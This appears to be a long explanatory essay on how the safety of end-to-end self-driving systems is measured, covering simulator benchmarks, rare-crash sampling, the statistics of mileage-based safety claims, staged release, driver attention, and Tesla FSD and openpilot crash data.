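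The best result in the July survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) is a driving score of 89.72 with a success rate of 73.73%. Despite the high driving score, the model failed on more than a quarter of the routes. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), each route is only about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous situation, in a town that the models may have seen in training. The whole test covers about 33 km of driving.

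Wang and colleagues checked whether path error and NAVSIM scores predict driving scores on Bench2Drive. For seven models, the correlation between the rankings by path error and by driving score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. For eight models ranked by NAVSIM score instead, the correlation with the driving-score ranking was 0.90. NAVSIM is thus a much better guide than path error, at least to results in another simulator.

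The exceptions matter for safety. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but came only fifth of the eight on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because the version of the driving score they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately. They found that progress predicted the driving score better than avoiding collisions did (0.83 against 0.45), partly because all eight models avoided collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of NAVSIM cases, which leaves little difference to measure. Even the best rate, a 0.5% chance of a collision every four seconds, would be far too dangerous on a real road.

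### Testing recovery without a full simulation

Neither nuScenes nor the first version of NAVSIM tests whether a car can recover from its own errors. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added such a test to NAVSIM's second version, using a fraction of the computation that a full simulation needs. In the first stage, the model plans four seconds from a real image, as in the first version. In the second, it plans again from artificial images of the scene four seconds later, viewed from up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, and from further ahead or behind. Software generates these images in advance with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs in space and can draw it from new positions.

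The second stage gives more weight to starting points near where the model's first plan would have taken the car. If $s_1$ is the first score, $s_2^i$ the score from starting point $i$ and $\hat w^i$ its weight, the result is

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i$$

Suppose a model scores 0.9 in the first stage. In the second stage, it scores 0.9 again from the closest starting point, which has a weight of 0.7, but it drives off the road and scores zero from another, which has a weight of 0.3. The weighted average for the second stage is 0.63, so the final score is 0.9 × 0.63, or about 57 out of 100.

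Results on navhard, the set of difficult scenes that uses this method, are far lower than on the ordinary test. The model MomWorld scores 90.1 on ordinary scenes, in a single stage under the second version's scoring rules, but only 42.8 on navhard. *SimWAM* (2026) reports that human drivers score 90.3 on the same ordinary test. Multiplying the scores from two stages explains only part of MomWorld's drop, since scoring 90 percent in each stage would still give 81.

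In March 2026, the top score on navhard was 56.6, set by a rule-based planner that receives the exact positions of everything around it. The best camera-based entry scored 54.5. Xiong and colleagues have since reached 59.4 using only cameras. That is rapid progress, but the score also means that the best planner still gets many of these situations badly wrong.

Cao and colleagues compared their two-stage test with full closed-loop simulation for 83 planners. The two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, while a single-stage score explained 70%. The planners read exact positions from the simulator instead of images, so the result supports the two-stage method but does not test the artificial images.

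### Can a learned simulator be a fair judge?

A simulator has to show the model realistic images. Cao and colleagues tested whether artificial images were realistic enough, using a planner trained only on real ones. It scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial versions of the same views. On artificial images from shifted positions, its score fell to 44.2, even though it identified the road and vehicles almost as well as in the unshifted artificial images. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from the unfamiliar positions, not from flaws in the images.

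This check is sensible, but it used one planner and a filtered set of scenes. The filter removed recordings in which water droplets or lens flare spoiled the camera image, because these are hard to reconstruct. A high score on navhard is therefore weak evidence of how a model drives in low sun or heavy rain. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's cameras perform in glare, among other conditions.

The other road users in a simulation also have to behave realistically, and cars that only repeat their recorded movements don't. In NAVSIM's second version, other vehicles brake for the car ahead according to a simple formula and stay in the middle of their lanes, while pedestrians still repeat the recording. *NAVSIM* found that adding such reactions to a full simulation hardly changed how well its scores matched the closed-loop results. That is reassuring for comparing models, but these simulations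 don't include drivers who are drunk, angry or looking at a phone.

HUGSIM goes further by running a continuous closed-loop drive through scenes reconstructed from real camera images. It updates the car and the surrounding traffic at every step, and its score combines the share of the route completed with safety and comfort (*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, 2026). Xiong and colleagues report the highest published score for an end-to-end model, 0.548 out of 1.

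Their training data, however, included 300,000 images made with HUGSIM. The model could adapt to the simulator's visual style, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would perform with a real camera. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* avoids this by testing planners trained only on NAVSIM's real images.

The problem is more serious when the same world model both trains and tests a policy. Suppose a world model shows a car 0.4 metres off centre whenever it is really 0.5 metres off. A policy trained there learns to steer back 0.5 metres when the image shows an offset of 0.4. This looks perfect in the same world model, but on a real road the camera will show the full 0.5 metres and the policy will correct by about 0.63, which is 25% too much. More test drives in that world model would not reveal the error. comma's world model once moved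 the view less than it should have, and comma found out by measuring the images with a separate network.

Future anchoring would make comma's world model especially likely to pass a bad policy, because it tends to hide the crashes that the policy would cause. comma instead ran its paper's closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, which has less realistic images but is unlikely to make the same mistakes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues that a world model used for training should above all reproduce collisions, other drivers' reactions and traffic violations correctly. This matters even more for a world model used for testing, because people easily mistake convincing images for correct predictions.

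### From the simulator to a real car

Little evidence shows that simulator scores predict safety on real roads. Cao and colleagues say they do not claim this for pseudo-simulation, and Codevilla and colleagues wanted their study repeated with real cars.

In one of the few direct comparisons, in 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated pedestrian-crossing tests on a closed track in California, using a real self-driving car and a dummy pedestrian. Most of the cases that were dangerous in the simulator were also dangerous on the track, and nearly all the cases that were safe in the simulator were also safe on the track. This supports using a simulator to decide what to test on a track. But the tests covered only a few variations of one situation, and even a small share of cases wrongly classed as safe would matter if a developer skipped track testing.

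comma's field trial offers a weaker comparison. MetaDrive could tell that both on-policy models stayed in their lane, but not which one drivers would keep engaged for more of their miles.

Road tests also have limits. When a safety driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. Companies have no common standard for when the driver should take over, so their takeover rates are hard to compare. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds that published road tests use different cars, sensors, routes and measures, and that most university researchers have no access to a test vehicle.

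### Searching for rare crashes

Scenario-based testing starts with a list of situations, such as another car cutting in, and varies the details. Ten details with five possible values each give 9.8 million combinations, which would take three years of simulated driving at ten seconds per run. Developers can run a smaller fixed set, but Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warn that repeated testing on the same few cases leads to software that passes those cases but handles few others. A program that searches for any failure at all often finds bizarre cases that would almost never happen.

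Norden and colleagues instead estimated how often openpilot would fail in ordinary traffic. Choosing simulated situations at random is too slow. If a run fails with probability $p$, the number of runs needed to estimate $p$ with a typical relative error of $\epsilon$ is

$$N \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

With one failure in 10,000 runs and an error of 10%, that is about a million runs.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester runs dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If $P_0(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimate is

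$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{P_0(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a car crashes only in severe glare, which affects one run in 1,000, and that it crashes in 10% of those runs. Its true crash rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 random runs would most likely produce no crash at all. If the tester instead puts severe glare into half of the runs, about 50 of the 1,000 will end in a crash. To correct for the added glare, each counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a crash. The estimated rate is then 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Its typical error is about 14%, and random sampling would need more than 500,000 runs to match that.

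The estimate is correct only if the tester has the right frequency for severe glare and has included every situation in which the car crashes. If severe glare occurs in three runs out of 1,000 instead of the assumed one, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. If the car also crashes in a situation the tester didn't think to include, the estimate will be too low, and nothing in the results will indicate the error.

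Norden and colleagues didn't know in advance which situations were dangerous, so they searched in stages. They began with 450 random highway runs and ranked them by how close the cars came to colliding. They replaced the safest runs with slightly altered copies of more dangerous ones, and repeated this until they reached failures. The probability of failure is the product of the fractions of runs dangerous enough to advance at each stage. For example, if one run in ten advances at each of four stages, the failure rate is one in 10,000. A network then learned to generate more situations like the failures. For the most dangerous events, the method needed about a hundredth as many runs as random sampling. An earlier version, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as random sampling.

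In the simulator, openpilot crashed or came within a tenth of a second of crashing about once in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once in 1,250 miles. Many of these failures happened in direct sun or heavy rain. In one, the network lost track of the car ahead in the glare, and its output correctly showed high uncertainty about the car's position. The planning code did not account for that uncertainty properly, and openpilot accelerated into the car. Testing the network or the planner alone would probably have missed this failure.

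The figure of 1,250 miles comes from simulating an old version of openpilot on one stretch of highway with five other cars. The simulation had no radar and no driver who could brake, so the real crash rate was probably much lower. But each run lasted only ten seconds and left out most of what happens on a real road. The method is more useful than the number because a developer can repeat it for every new version and see whether failures are becoming rarer.

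### What comma checks before a release

comma's public description of openpilot lists automatic tests that run after every change to the code, further tests on real devices, and a "testing closet" where ten devices continuously replay recorded drives. Replay is well suited to finding software that freezes, runs too slowly or suddenly produces different outputs from the same video. It can't show whether a new driving model will stay in its lane, so comma also runs its models in closed-loop simulation, and users of the nightly version drive with new software before most customers receive it.

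For version 0.10, the simulated tests included the 25 approaches to a stopped car. A model that passed all 25 could still fail about one such approach in nine, because a model with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing them all by luck.

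## How many miles would it take to prove that a system is safe?

The calculation behind comma's 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car also works for miles on the road. Suppose that a system has fatal crashes at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a fatal crash is then

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $rn = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3, so

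$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

If a system drives that many miles without a fatal crash, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $r$. This means a system with a rate of $r$ or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean this system is 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

### Hundreds of millions of miles, or billions

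In 2025, US traffic crashes killed 1.10 people per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 the year before, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At that rate, the formula gives 272 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99, which raises the result to 303 million miles.

These rates count deaths, but the formula only holds for independent events, and deaths in the same crash aren't independent. In 2023, 40,901 people died on US roads in 37,654 fatal crashes, or 1.09 per crash. At that ratio, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles correspond to about 1.01 fatal crashes, so the test takes 296 million miles.

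The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks.

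The requirement that nobody die is harder to meet. A system as safe as human drivers would pass this test 5% of the time. A system twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. After one fatal crash, the required distance rises from $3/r$ to $4.7/r$, and after two it rises to $6.3/r$. A developer who extends the test after each crash gets several chances to pass, so the risk of approving a bad system is higher than 5%.

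Showing that a system is better than human drivers takes far longer. Let $H$ be the human rate and $A$ the improvement, so that the system's true rate is $(1-A)H$. Kalra and Paddock's formula then becomes

$$n = \frac{(1-A)\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{A^2 H}$$

The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a system that is better. Demonstrating a 20% improvement in the death rate would take 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the system about 99. The difference of 25 is only two and a half times the expected random variation in such a count, about 10. Without the 0.842, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would miss such a system half the time. Because $A$ is squared, small improvements are almost impossible to demonstrate, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

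### Can lesser crashes stand in for deaths?

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so proving that a system is safe on those measures takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles required for three kinds of event.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
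| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Peter Bishop, a software safety specialist, argued on a mailing list that testers should count crashes. Seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. The test would then take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year (Bishop, 2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*).

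The argument holds only if a crash is as likely to kill someone when the system is driving as when a human is. Human drivers cause about one death per 174 reported crashes. Suppose a system halves the human crash rate to 95 per 100 million miles by avoiding bumps in car parks and slow traffic. If it sometimes fails to see stationary vehicles on highways, its remaining crashes may cause one death per 50 crashes. It would then cause 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. This concern is realistic for openpilot, since at least two of the crashes in NHTSA's investigation happened on highways. Developers can check part of the assumption by recording the speed of each impact and using it to estimate how likely a death was.

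A comparison with human drivers must also count the same events for both. Drivers don't report many minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock give 382 crashes per 100 million miles as a possible true rate, twice the reported rate. A car that logs every scrape will look bad compared with police statistics, while a device that loses contact after a crash may look safer than it is.

Missing detail can do similar damage. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. In their invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by failing to intervene. An assessor whose log records only "four failures" can't tell unnecessary braking from a missed obstacle. They show that conclusions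 drawn from such data can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

### Two fatal crashes in 414.6 million miles

Two of the five crashes in NHTSA's comma investigation were fatal, and comma says cars with its devices have driven 414.6 million miles. Those figures give a rate of 0.48 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, less than half the US rate of about 1.01.

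With only two crashes, very different true rates could have produced this result by chance. The lower limit of the usual 95% interval is the rate at which two or more crashes would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would. The expected numbers of crashes at those limits are 0.242 and 7.22. Dividing them by 4.146, the distance in hundreds of millions of miles, gives the interval in crashes per 100 million miles.

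| Miles counted | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 414.6 million | 0.48 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Half, if openpilot was engaged for only half of them | 0.96 | 0.12 to 3.49 |

Both intervals contain the US rate. On the full mileage, openpilot could be anywhere from 17 times as safe as average US driving to 1.7 times as dangerous. On half the mileage, which is closer to the 56% engagement that comma once reported, the estimate is almost the same as the US rate and the upper limit is about 3.5 times that rate. If openpilot's rate stayed at 0.48, the upper limit would fall below the US rate of 1.01 only after about 1.45 billion miles and seven fatal crashes.

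The two crashes killed three people, so the death rate on the full mileage is 0.72 per 100 million miles. This is the rate to compare with 1.10, which also counts deaths; using the rate of 0.48 fatal crashes instead would slightly favor openpilot. The interval should be based on the two crashes rather than the three deaths, because two of the deaths happened in the same Toyota and so were not independent.

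The inputs are also doubtful. NHTSA has not publicly confirmed that openpilot was engaged in both fatal crashes, and Lambert reports that the device in the Louisiana crash appears to have been running third-party software. Other fatal crashes may be missing. The mileage includes older devices that the investigation doesn't cover. Much of the engaged driving was probably on highways, where US deaths per mile are roughly half the average. Attentive drivers will also have prevented some crashes. Finally, a rate calculated just after a cluster of crashes has prompted an investigation tends to be too high.

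### What happens to old miles after an update

Different versions of openpilot drove the 414.6 million miles. The early ones steered by lane lines, and the latest learned in a world model. Retraining a network can change all of its parameters, so a version that brakes better for parked cars may be worse at something nobody tested. Even a targeted correction may not fully fix the problem, as NHTSA found with Waymo's school-bus update.

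Miles driven by earlier versions of a system should count as some evidence that an updated version is safe, but it is difficult to say how much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises both counting every old mile in full, which leads to overconfidence, and starting again from zero after each update, which wastes relevant evidence.

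One answer is Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what an assessor had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* argued in 1993 that testing alone could not establish the extreme reliability that some software needs, so part of the confidence has to come from elsewhere. But ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible crash rate. When there are few or no crashes to correct them, badly chosen probabilities can determine the result.

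Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the system has met an ambitious target rate $\epsilon$. The mathematics then finds the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this statement. To rule out a rate above $p$ after $n$ miles without a death, the worst case is a system that either just meets the target or is just worse than $p$, and the odds that it is acceptable are

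$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$$

Suppose $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the target is a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, requires improving those odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than RAND's 275 million.

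The saving depends entirely on being 90% sure, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify, such as one that stops the car. openpilot's panda is simple enough to verify, but it has no information about the road, so it can't support a claim about collisions. For a learned policy on consumer hardware, the 10% case looks more realistic.

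Under this method, a single death makes the test much longer. To claim a rate of 0.41 per 100 million miles after one death, the confident assessor needs 3.9 billion miles, while an assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. An early death would be very unlikely if the system were a hundred times safer than people, so it undermines the belief that made the test short.

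### How sure is the developer that the new version is better?

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80%, about 170 million.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessment of the old version started with 90% confidence that it was safe, while that of the new one starts with only 80% confidence that it is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, had studied the same problem for software that people believe to be better than its predecessor. Beyond a certain point, extra miles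 on the old version can raise the number required for the new one. The longer the old version's flawless record, the more an assessor has to consider that the new version may not match it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a lower estimate of what old evidence is worth. In their example, the software stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less, because winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. They leave software changes for later work.

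Small doubts matter because the bad case can be so much worse than the good one. Strigini (2025) illustrated this with a system that its assessors are 90% sure has a one in 10 million chance of a mishap per mission. If they are wrong, the chance might be one in 100. The overall chance is then

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

or one in 1,000, almost all of it from the doubt. Strigini recommends a backup claim that would hold even if the main one failed. If other evidence limits the bad case to one in 10,000, the overall chance drops to about one in 100,000. For a driving model, the factory's emergency braking might support such a claim, provided that it still works and can see what the model missed.

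### Releasing to a few cars first

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes limiting how widely a new system operates at first and extending its use as safe miles accumulate. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a system will never cause a fatal crash, and doesn't know what its fatal crash rate would be otherwise. Before the system has driven, the chance of a fatal crash in the first stage could be as high as 10%. After $n$ miles without one, that chance is at most 2.6% over the next $n$ miles and 0.4% over the next $n/10$. The developer can therefore keep the risk of each stage low by expanding in small steps.

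Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that a developer may have to release a learned system while its safety is still uncertain. They require that the expected level of safety be acceptable and that the developer can rely on feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly. People who share the road with the first cars bear much of the remaining risk without having agreed to it.

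Staged release also lets a developer compare versions. If comma gave a new model to a random half of its users, both halves would drive in the same weeks and in similar traffic, so a difference in crashes would probably come from the software. At roughly the human rate of reported crashes, about 10 million miles on each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the crash rate. Detecting a 20% increase would take nearly 180 million miles on each. Simulators can run both versions through identical situations and find smaller differences, but only in the situations they simulate.

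### The objection from frequent releases

A company that releases a new driving model every few weeks will never gather enough miles on any one model to prove that it is safe. If 30,000 cars each drive 12,000 miles a year, with the system engaged for half of those miles, they cover about 21 million engaged miles in six weeks. At the US rate, the expected number of fatal crashes over that distance is 0.2, so the most likely result is zero. Zero fatal crashes would rule out only rates above 14 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the US rate.

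Developers can reply that six weeks is long enough to catch a large increase in ordinary crashes, and that delaying a real improvement also leads to avoidable deaths. They can also use the combined record of all versions to judge how well the company develops and checks its software. If the company's methods have produced 20 releases with a low average crash rate, the 21st will probably have a low rate too.

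This is a fair argument for supervised systems, but an average can hide a bad version. If one release in ten is five times as dangerous as the others, the overall rate rises by only 40%, and fatal crashes are too rare to show which release was responsible. The argument also fails if the company changes its methods, as comma did when it began training in a world model. A developer who wants to rely on miles as evidence can release less often, or keep the driving model fixed while updating everything else.

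### Safer than whom?

The calculations so far use the average US driver as the standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or speeding. It also includes old cars and motorcycles, and Kalra and Paddock put the motorcycle death rate at about 23 per 100 million miles. Replacing all driving with a system slightly safer than the average would reduce total deaths. But a sober, careful driver in a modern car might be in more danger after switching to it.

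An attentive driver is a harder standard to meet than an average one. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober driving makes up nearly all miles, leaving those crashes out lowers the 2025 rate to about 0.65 deaths per 100 million miles. A system would then have to drive about 460 million miles without a death, up from 272 million. To show that a system is ten times safer than average, a developer needs 2.7 billion miles without a death.

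For somebody deciding whether to buy a comma four, the relevant comparison is the crash rate of the same driver in the same car, with its factory safety features but without the device. No national statistic gives that rate. comma could estimate it from the miles its customers drive with openpilot switched off, though they probably switch it off where driving is difficult. If a later version drove without supervision, the fair comparison would be a person supervising a good assistance system, a combination that could be safer than either alone.

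Kalra warned that if standards are too strict, these cars might never get the widespread use that would be their true test. With so few miles, a demanding target would keep out good systems along with bad ones, because there would be too little evidence to show which ones met it. The standard may also change during a long test. US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer, but the rate was 1.10 in 2025.

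## What does the record on public roads show so far?

By February 2026, Tesla's customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That distance would satisfy many of the mileage tests that statisticians propose, but drivers were supervising the system, so the crash rate reflects the human and the machine working together. The driver decides where to engage the system and prevents some crashes by taking over. The driver may also stop paying attention and miss an error an alert driver would have caught.

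Suppose the system makes $\lambda$ errors per mile that would each cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and that the driver fails to catch a fraction $q$ of them. The rate of crashes caused by the system's errors is then

$$r = \lambda q$$

If such crashes happen once in 5 million miles, the system's error rate depends on how many of its dangerous errors the driver catches. The system makes one every 5,000 miles if the driver catches 99.9% of them, but one every 500,000 miles if the driver catches only 90%. The crash rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it how the system would do alone.

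Improving the system can lead to more crashes if the driver becomes less attentive. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to catch one in 1,000 of them. The car then crashes once every million miles. If an update reduces the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 50, the car crashes once every 500,000 miles.

In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence prepared for European regulators, Tesla credits its low collision rates partly to drivers who take over and to the software that monitors them. It argues that judging FSD only on its manoeuvres would misrepresent its safety. This is fair for a Level 2 system, but it means that the same rates can't support a claim that FSD is ready to drive unsupervised.

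### Do drivers keep watching?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has studied for years how people supervise driving systems. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

In 2020, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported on 20 volunteers who each drove a car with driver assistance for a month. About ten of them drove a Volvo that could control both its steering and its speed. These drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, at the end of the month as at the beginning. Because the group was so small, the size of the effect is uncertain.

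Some of the same MIT researchers studied Tesla owners in their own cars. In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues compared where the owners looked just before and after they switched off Autopilot. With Autopilot on, 22% of glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% with it off. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 60 metres in two seconds.

Attention warnings help, but drivers adapt to them. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people new to Autopilot drove a Model 3 for about a month. Over about 12,000 miles, the car gave them 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, and many looked away or did something else again soon afterwards. Drivers may therefore get few escalated warnings because they have learned the timing, even if they still often look away.

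IIHS also rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems in 2024. It rated only Lexus's Teammate as acceptable, two systems as marginal, and 11 as poor, including Autopilot and FSD. To do well, a system had to monitor both the driver's eyes and hands. Tesla has changed its software since then, and openpilot was not among the 14.

openpilot did very well in an earlier test by Consumer Reports. In 2020 the magazine gave it 78 points out of 100, ahead of General Motors' Super Cruise with 69 and Autopilot with 57, and liked the way its cabin camera checked that the driver was watching the road. comma argues that a camera measures attention more directly than a sensor in the steering wheel, since a person can hold the wheel while reading a message. The argument is sound as far as it goes. But the Consumer Reports test used the comma two and software that is now six years old, and it compared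 features and performance, not crashes.

Tesla offers its own evidence that FSD drivers stay alert. In 2025, its cars recorded 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 highway miles with FSD engaged and 1.34 in manual driving. However, Tesla describes its drowsiness warning as responding to "fatigued driving patterns". If the detector depends partly on how a person steers, it may find less fatigue with FSD because the software is steering. Tired people may also use FSD more or less often than alert people, which could skew the comparison.

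Tesla also counted 513 million lane changes with FSD over two months, of which 2.5%, or about 13 million, followed an attention warning within seven seconds. The percentage depends on how strict the monitor is, because a lenient one gives inattentive drivers few warnings. In a separate test, drivers were more likely to check a mirror, window or screen before an FSD lane change to the right (92%) than before a manual one (81%). Most of them were Tesla's engineering drivers in Europe, whose job is to watch the system.

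### How Tesla counts crashes

Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, and minor if it sets off neither but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The company counts a collision as an FSD collision if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla includes collisions regardless of who caused them, which avoids arguments about blame.

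The *Article 39* figures for North America cover four types of road separately, from January to October 2025. The comparison group is people driving Teslas themselves, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
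| Arterial (main through road) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

In total, drivers using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, or one per 5 million miles. Manual drivers had 12,668 in 25 billion miles, or one per 2 million. The rate with FSD is 61% lower, but people use FSD more on highways, where crashes are rarer. If manual drivers had covered the same distance on FSD's mix of roads, crashing at their usual rate for each type of road, they would have had about 752 major collisions. The FSD total is 49% lower than that.

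Tesla advertises a far more flattering comparison. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page gives one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, a factor of eight. The two numbers count different kinds of crashes. Tesla estimates the US average from crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and many towed cars have not set off an airbag. US cars are also more than 12 years old on average, so many of them lack automatic emergency braking.

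Tesla acknowledges some of these problems and considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that FSD should be compared with Teslas that have the same safety features. With that comparison, FSD's advantage in the company's November 2025 figures falls from 5.9 times to 1.8 times (Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*).

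Even this comparison may favour newer cars, because the FSD figures include only cars with Tesla's fourth-generation computer, while the manual group seems to include older cars.

### What the comparison leaves out

*Article 39* states that Tesla can't adjust its fleet figures for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. These things matter because drivers choose when to use FSD. Suppose that on some type of road, rain, glare or roadworks make 10% of the miles hard, and that there are 4 major collisions per million hard miles and 0.4 per million easy ones. Suppose also that FSD has no effect on safety and that drivers use it for 7% of their miles, about the share in Tesla's data, all of them easy.

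Out of every 100 million miles, 7 million are then FSD miles, with 2.8 collisions, or 0.4 per million. The other 93 million include all 10 million hard miles and have 73 collisions, or 0.79 per million. FSD appears to be 49% safer even though it prevented no collisions.

These numbers are invented, and real drivers do use FSD in rain and roadworks, so the actual effect is probably smaller. But the example shows that drivers' choices could account for much of the difference in Tesla's data. Koopman adds that FSD can switch itself off in strong glare, leaving the human to drive at some of the most dangerous moments.

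He also objects to the five-second limit, since the limit for federal crash reports is 30 seconds. If FSD gets a car into a dangerous position, the driver takes over and the car crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's statistics count that as a manual crash. But a 30-second limit would include some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD. Tesla could publish results for both limits.

One fatal crash shows why it is hard to classify crashes as automated or manual. In August 2026 a Model Y crossed a median in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Model Y's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed*, matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked the automation as "Verified Engaged". A researcher using only police reports would have counted the crash as manual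 driving. However, the federal label doesn't establish that the software was steering when the car left the road.

Tesla publishes no separate count of deaths, and Koopman notes that its automatic reporting can fail in the most destructive crashes. His objection to Tesla's ratio of highway to other crashes is weaker. He finds it suspicious because it does not match the national ratio of rural to urban deaths, but the two ratios divide the road network differently. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

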